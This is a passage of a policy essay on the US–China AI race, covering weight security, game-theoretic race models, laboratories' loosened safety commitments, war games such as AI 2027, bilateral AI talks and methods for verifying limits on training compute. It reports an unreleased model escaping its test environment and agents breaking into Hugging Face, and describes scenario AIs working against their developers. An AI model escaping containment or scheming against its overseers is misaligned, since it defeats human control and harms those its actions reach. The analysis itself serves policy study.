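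Meeting SL5 would be expensive, slow laboratories down and lose them customers. It would probably require keeping the weights on isolated networks, redesigning some hardware and closely vetting everyone with access. A company that sells a model to millions of people over the internet can't easily isolate it. The company could keep its best model offline for research, but would then lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

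### Open models, papers and people

An American laboratory can also lose a lead by releasing its models openly. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers connected to the Chinese military had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for analysing intelligence. Open models now flow mostly from China to the United States, but China's releases matter more for third countries. Russia, for example, can now download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot built its models partly by copying Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then abilities that Anthropic tried to keep from China have also reached Russia, without Anthropic's safeguards.

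Rivals could once catch up largely by reading published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. American laboratories now publish much less about their best methods, but rivals can still learn from a product that an idea works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid its reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and explained its methods in detail, which also helped American developers.

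Researchers who move take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. The United States has also driven researchers out. Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government held him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme.

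American visa policy could repeat that mistake on a larger scale. In MacroPolo's 2022 survey, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and slightly fewer had earned it in the United States. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need to work in America. A large laboratory can afford the fee for a leading researcher but may hesitate to pay it for a promising graduate, who might then join a Chinese company such as DeepSeek.

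### What secrecy costs

Security measures protect a lead only if they prevent a larger loss of time than they cause. Suppose that dividing researchers into separate teams, each with access to only part of the work, slows research by 10%, which loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If the main danger is the theft of one technique that would shorten the lead by four to five months, the separation has to reduce the yearly chance of that theft by about 26 percentage points to break even. It would be much easier to justify if the thief might otherwise take the whole model.

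Suspicion also drives staff away. A second researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said one reason was the company's description of China as an "adversarial nation". He moved to another American-owned laboratory, but others might not. Vetting individuals for foreign pressure, debts or undisclosed jobs would have been more relevant to Ding's case than excluding everyone born in China, and would lose far fewer people.

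Defences against distillation affect honest customers too. The federal agencies advise laboratories to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so customers who were wrongly suspected would get bad answers. O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions.

Secrecy can also alarm a rival. If Beijing can no longer tell what American laboratories are doing, it may assume the worst, and deterrence by sabotage depends on each side being able to watch the other. But guarding weights requires much less secrecy than guarding ideas, because hardly anyone at a laboratory needs to be able to copy the weights, while most researchers need to discuss methods. A laboratory could therefore protect its weights and still let outsiders see how large its training runs are and what its models can do. A worried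 government would learn more from that than from a stolen file.

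## Whether racing makes loss of control more likely

Racing could make a model more likely to act against its developers' intentions, because a developer in a hurry may skip precautions it would otherwise take. Even a careful developer would have less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. Guarding a model's weights from spies does not reduce this risk.

*Against racing to AGI* explains the problem of time with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, development is safe as long as an AI's capability stays below the highest level its developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that limit, and restraint keeps the AI below it. A race weakens restraint and cuts short the research that can only be done on the newest models.

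### The race to the precipice

Both sides of the American debate can cite the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect that probability.

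A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or how much it minds the other team winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

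- It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and expects about s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is higher than that. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

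| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Doubling the lead to 0.4 would help as much as halving the enmity. The model can therefore be cited correctly both by people who want the United States to stay far ahead and by people who want it to get on better with China. But few policies change only one of the two numbers. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader could take no more precautions than before.

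Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the calculation above. If the United States is ahead, the precautions it can take and still win depend on how much China fears an American victory. So the United States would have a selfish reason to reassure China, even if it didn't intend to slow down.

### When knowing more is dangerous

The model's most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Suppose enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the range of safety. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

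| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether skipping a precaution would change the result, and on average it probably wouldn't. If two teams discover they are nearly equal, they know that a small reduction in precautions could decide the race. Knowing more can therefore increase the danger, but when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge.

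This seems to count against inspections and any deterrence that depends on rivals watching each other, although each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy using a model in which two firms continuously respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This model is the better guide to whether openness helps, because laboratories do watch and respond to each other's releases.

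### How much danger would make rivals slow down?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms race if the risk of disaster is low, and self-interest rules out permanent racing if it is high. In between, either can happen. Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% a year if both kept pace with safety research. Both would do better by racing unless the risk of disaster from racing exceeded about 10% a year. Most other people would find even 2% a year intolerable, but these firms consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, whose governments would presumably consider more than profits.

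*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. A company considering a risky investment can normally avoid the risk by waiting. But if a rival state's AI would cause the same catastrophe, waiting offers a government no protection. The risk is the same whether it goes first or lets its rival go first, so the risk doesn't affect the choice, and both race towards something they fear. This holds only if each side believes that the other will go ahead regardless and is just as likely to cause a disaster. A government that thought its rival might also hold back would have a reason to wait.

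Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down equally. Suppose instead that each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units. The follower would have to cut its safety by D/k to overtake, so the leader could maintain a safety level of D/(ke). With a lead (D) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 would double the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Some safety work also improves the product. Training on human feedback made chatbots less offensive and much more useful, and companies would do it in any race. Competition threatens the precautions that only add delay, such as holding back a finished model for two months of tests.

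In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Roussel and colleagues include uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, so luck also affects who wins. If luck matters a great deal, skipping a precaution improves a team's chances less, but the leading team is also less sure of winning.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. In its scenario, three laboratories divide their compute between customers, safety and research into more capable models. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they all follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months, and the chance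 falls to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose the assumed speed, so these figures aren't forecasts. The comparisons within the model are more useful. Raising every laboratory's safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, so having more time reduces the risk far more than spending more on safety. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

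Gan also separates two reasons laboratories go too fast. Each wants to beat the others, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. The desire to win accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and about 44% if that chance is 25%.

Slowing down would not always help. If the danger came only from having powerful AI in use, and were the same at every level of capability, a slower pace would add months of exposure. Compute also keeps accumulating during a slowdown, so a laboratory that resumed at full speed would advance faster than before. Gan's results depend on safety researchers using the extra time well.

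### What people do when they fall behind

Theory predicts that whoever is behind in a race will be tempted to take risks, and a recent experiment gives this some support. The experiment builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careless developers move faster at each step but bear the risk themselves.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played such a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe" and moved one step, or chose "Unsafe" and moved one and a half steps. "Unsafe" also paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

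Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but the state of the race did. Those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

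Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a government will become careful just because the danger has grown.

### What laboratories have done under pressure

The clearest evidence comes from companies' policies. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.

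OpenAI later made some of its safeguards conditional on its rivals' conduct. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

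The Decoder noted that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers got days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI says automated tests let it check models more often, so the amount of testing may not have fallen as much as the time. But automated tests are much better at finding known problems than new ones.

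Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral promises if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor).

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models in only two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The leader in the 2013 model behaves in much the same way, taking safety precautions only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic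 says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blames the change on ambiguous test results, slow government action and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as protection against the most capable spy agencies. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. So rivals do copy precautions, at least when the cost is reasonable. Anthropic describes the cost of its own early safeguards that way, but expects later ones to be much harder to implement.

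A frightening incident can also outweigh competitive pressure for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

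No law required any of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

The space race is a partial precedent for a race to superintelligence. In January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. In April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1, which his superiors had launched even though its uncrewed test flights had gone badly. Each country then went at least 18 months without launching another crew, and the United States still reached the Moon in 1969. Rivals can pause for a long time and then resume a race when an accident is visible and limited, but they might not be able to pause if a superintelligence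 escaped control.

### Are Chinese laboratories more careless?

Chinese laboratories have published fewer safety tests than the leading American ones, and the DeepSeek model that CAISI tested was far easier to misuse. If a slowdown by the more careful side would let the less careful side win, racing could be the safer choice.

The difference in safety between countries is less clear than that argument requires. In the Future of Life Institute's index of December 2025, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ for safety, but xAI and Meta, also American, got a D, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and may grade harshly, but it used the same standards for every company. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only in August.

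The companies with low grades were mostly behind the leaders, which fits the idea that followers take more risks. It also fits simpler explanations, such as that safety researchers are expensive and some founders don't consider the danger serious. Published tests are an imperfect measure because a company can test carefully without publishing the results, or publish a long report and release the model anyway.

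### Companies and countries

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Nearly all the direct evidence of weaker safeguards concerns the companies. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer", wherever it is based, and Google's 2023 change was a response to another Californian company.

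American laboratories are also much closer to one another in capability than to China. OpenAI took about three weeks to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, while Chinese laboratories needed months. If each month of lead is worth 0.05 in the 2013 model, a laboratory one month ahead of an American rival, with enmity of 0.25, could keep safety at 0.2. If it were nine months ahead of China, with enmity of 1, it could keep safety at 0.45 in that race. The American rival therefore sets the tighter limit on safety, even though enmity between the two companies is lower.

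On those numbers, a law that bound every American laboratory would let them all be much more cautious without losing the lead over China. Merging the laboratories would also end the domestic race, but it would concentrate their power. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) makes this argument for commercial competition. A windfall clause, under which developers promise to share extraordinary profits, might lower enmity without a merger, because the losers would also receive a share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model.

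Competition with China weakens safety mostly indirectly, by giving American politicians a reason not to pass safety laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies must be free of cumbersome rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

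It is difficult to tell how often China is the real reason for opposing AI regulation. Politicians who dislike regulation would oppose it anyway, and companies that want to avoid rules have an incentive to mention China. The argument has not always prevented regulation either. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025.

### War games and *AI 2027*

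Several groups have acted out a race to superintelligence, because nobody can observe one before it happens. In Intelligence Rising, a board game for training decision-makers, typically four teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This was the moderator's judgment, and another moderator might have ruled differently.

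Some exercises cannot show how likely people are to lose control of AI, because they begin after it has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND ran with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. In each session, rogue AI agents had already launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the players had to work out what was happening and recommend a response.

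The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 after running about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. China steals one of its models, and a Chinese project stays about two months behind. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them.

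The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps going because it fears China, and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down, builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and still finishes ahead. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a version in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind it. This leaves much less time to deal with a model like Agent-4.

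*AI 2027* makes the mechanism easy to understand, but one disaster in its two endings does not mean a 50% risk. It assumes that Agent-4 would be disloyal, that the researchers would notice, and that a short delay would be enough to fix the problem. War game moderators make similar assumptions when they decide how hard AI is to control, so a count of games that ended in disaster would mostly measure the designers' beliefs.

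War games are better at exposing bad plans than at predicting how a rival will respond. In 1983 the Pentagon played a war game called Proud Prophet, in which the secretary of defense secretly took part. Some strategists had expected limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet Union back down, but in the game they escalated into a war that killed about half a billion people. The game could not prove that the Soviet Union would have responded that way, but it gave officials good reason to distrust the plan. A game about AI could similarly test a government's plan to race until the last moment and then slow down. The organisers could run it many times with different players, changing only the size of the lead or what each team knew about the other, and see how many leaders actually slowed down.

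## Whether the United States and China could agree and check each other

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, hold talks on AI and warn each other about accidents. None of these agreements limits how capable AI systems may become, and neither country can check whether the other keeps its promises. A halt or a joint slowdown would need a limit that both accepted and a way to check that each was keeping to it.

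### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither military wanted to give up that decision and neither country can inspect the software in the other's command bunkers. Even at this meeting, Biden complained of Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the American readout kept by the American Presidency Project.

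Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the technology rivalry. A few days later, a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

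U.S. and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trade negotiators are an odd choice for these discussions because they do not usually test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

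The most concrete result came from the second meeting, in Washington later that month, where the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026), but Xinhua's list of eight does not include that promise.

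The two governments also described the dialogue differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and the foreign ministry said only that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The difference is harmless for a hotline, but in a treaty it could hide a disagreement about which systems the limits cover.

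If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But by mid-November the governments had not said which incidents would justify a call, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

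A crisis line between the two countries helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries now plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. This may make another refusal less likely.

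### Different accounts of Shenzhen

The accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not explain what they are. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

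Neither agreement appears in the official Chinese account, which Xiong edited. In that account, Xi repeats his call for human control and asks the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, and Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Beijing may have left out a real agreement, or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound like one.

Bessent's wording is open to dispute and does not specify what an inspector should look for. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions", which would rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself when there are only seconds to react. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would allow most autonomous drones.

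Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the phrase as "robust regulation", which would be a broader objection. Both reports quote him as adding that he would not allow anything "to control and stifle" the technology. He could reject a world regulator and still sign an agreement with China alone, but a limit on training would be meant to control AI.

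The dialogue could still become more substantial. Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, expects slower progress because the two sides may prefer to build trust on easier subjects, such as farm trade (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

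### How inspectors could check a limit on training

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above a certain size. To verify that the United States and China were obeying such a ban, inspectors would have to find out where each country's advanced chips were, what they were being used for, and whether either country was hiding more.

Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues reviewed the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They concluded that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. The main methods have different gaps:

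| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | New chips that never reach a registered site | Chips sold or smuggled earlier | Ready, if governments open the factories |
| Locating chips remotely | Registered chips that have moved | Chips kept offline | Early software exists |
| Inspecting data centres | Missing or extra chips | Undeclared sites | Ready for counting chips |
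| Monitoring power and heat | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing | Ready |
| Rechecking the chips' work | Secret training on declared chips | Anything on undeclared chips | Research stage |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Breaches as they happen | Older chips without the hardware | Probably years away |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Potentially anything, including hidden sites | Secrets that a small, loyal group can keep | In use, but unpredictable |

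Counting chips is a natural first step because few factories make advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. To confirm that the chip was still there, a nearby server would send it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply over fibre within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer without extracting the key. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

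Inspectors visiting a site could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If the owner had secretly removed 1% of the chips, a random check of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Electricity meters and infrared satellite images could also show that a site was larger than its owner had declared, but they reveal much less about what it is computing.

To find that out, inspectors would have to check the work itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind:

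1. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, or a short fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the code and copies of the model at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick parts of the record at random, repeat that training and compare the results with the snapshots.
4. If a snapshot matches none of the declared training, the chips have been doing something else.

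Repeating a developer's training to check it is difficult in practice. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so the results may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. They would also have to repeat the training without seeing the developer's weights. They could use a sealed computer that reported only whether the results matched, but American and Chinese engineers would both have to trust it.

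Special hardware could enforce a limit directly. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed in 2025 to pair AI chips with a secure processor, in a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could block any large training run that lacked a licence from both governments. But new chips take years to design, and owners would have to refit or scrap the old ones. China would also suspect a hidden back door in American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a possible back door in the H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there was one.

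Most of the technical methods do nothing at a site that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues' scheme has six methods. If each independently had an even chance of catching a cheat, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. But three of them depend on devices in or attached to the chips, which nobody would install at a secret site. The other three depend on people, and on their own they would all fail one time in eight.

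A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk a long prison sentence or worse, so whistleblowers would probably be more useful against American cheating than Chinese. Washington would have to rely more on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. These sometimes work very well, as when Western agencies discovered Iran's uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow at least two years before it began operating. But a secret data centre may be harder to detect, because it can move into an existing building, while Fordow required years of tunnelling.

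### How large would a hidden data centre have to be?

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at half its 8-bit peak performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. A secret run could therefore break the limit in six months (about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds) with only 63 chips. They would cost about $2 million and use roughly as much electricity as 75 American homes.

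Satellites would not detect a site this small. It would also be far too small for the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, who considered only AI work that uses thousands of chips. But it would produce a fairly weak model. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation. Because MIRI's limit includes a safety margin, inspectors should worry more about how large a site would have to be to train a dangerous model.

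Nobody knows how much computation that would take. Suppose it is 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. For a six-month secret run, the site would shrink as follows:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 63,000 | 89 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7,000 | 10 megawatts |
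| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 780 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 87 | 0.12 megawatts |

At first the site would need its own substation and a lot of cooling, so an intelligence agency would have a good chance of finding it. The owner might still hide it beside an aluminium smelter that used far more power. After four years the site would fit in an ordinary office building. After six years and a few months, the dangerous model would no longer break the limit, unless the agreement also restricted research, as MIRI's draft does.

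The count of existing chips would have to be very accurate. If China has 750,000 restricted Nvidia chips, the low end of the range implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate, inspectors who found 90% of them would miss 75,000, more than enough for the first row of the table. To prevent the four-year version, inspectors would have to find about 99.9%.

A country that secretly trained a model over two years instead of six months would need only a quarter as many chips, but insiders would have more time to leak the secret and spies more time to find the site. If the other country had a 5% chance of discovering the site each month, it would stay secret for six months 74% of the time and for two years only 29% of the time. Inspectors can succeed without making cheating impossible, as long as they find it before the model is finished.

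### A treaty that worked and one that failed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country first declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched crews destroy the missiles and could return to declared sites at short notice.

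American inspectors also spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to tell them apart. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from about 2008, and left the treaty in 2019.

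The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did real medical work. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

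Without inspections, the Soviets could not be sure about the Americans either. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme of its own until he toured American sites in 1991. The United States had ended its programme more than 20 years earlier.

For now, verifying limits on frontier AI training would be more like verifying limits on missiles than on biological weapons. Training needs tens of thousands of chips from a few factories, in large buildings that use a lot of power, and inspectors can count all of these. But the INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. A data centre can have both permitted and prohibited uses, like a fermenter that can make either vaccines or anthrax, so inspectors also have to know what it is doing. Someone could also copy a finished model and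 use it elsewhere, just as they could grow a new culture of bacteria from a tiny sample.

As algorithms improve and the necessary hardware shrinks, dangerous AI projects will become harder to detect, more like biological weapons programs. An agreement modeled on the INF Treaty could work if the two countries began while such a project still needed a large amount of hardware. If they waited until it needed only a few hundred chips, they would have to depend on defectors, as Western governments did with the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, and might learn of a violation ten years too late.

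### Would a larger American lead help?

Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", as Lawder reported. Bessent credits the American lead for China's interest in AI talks. Chinese commentators instead say Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

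Each side claims that the other agreed to talk out of weakness, and the events of 2026 do not show who is right. The talks continued as the American lead shrank in the first half of the year and grew in the second. In November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI. This suggests that American pressure does not prevent Beijing from talking, but Beijing gives up very little by talking.

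A simple calculation suggests that a larger American lead would give China more to gain from a mutual halt and the United States less. In the earlier game where the winner has a 30% chance of losing control, a halt is worth 60 to each side and an even race is worth 5, so each side gains 55 by halting. If the American chance of winning rises to 90%, racing is worth 33 to the United States and −23 to China. A halt then gains China 83 and the United States 27, so both still prefer it. If neither government feared losing control, racing would be worth 90 to the United States, which would then refuse to stop.

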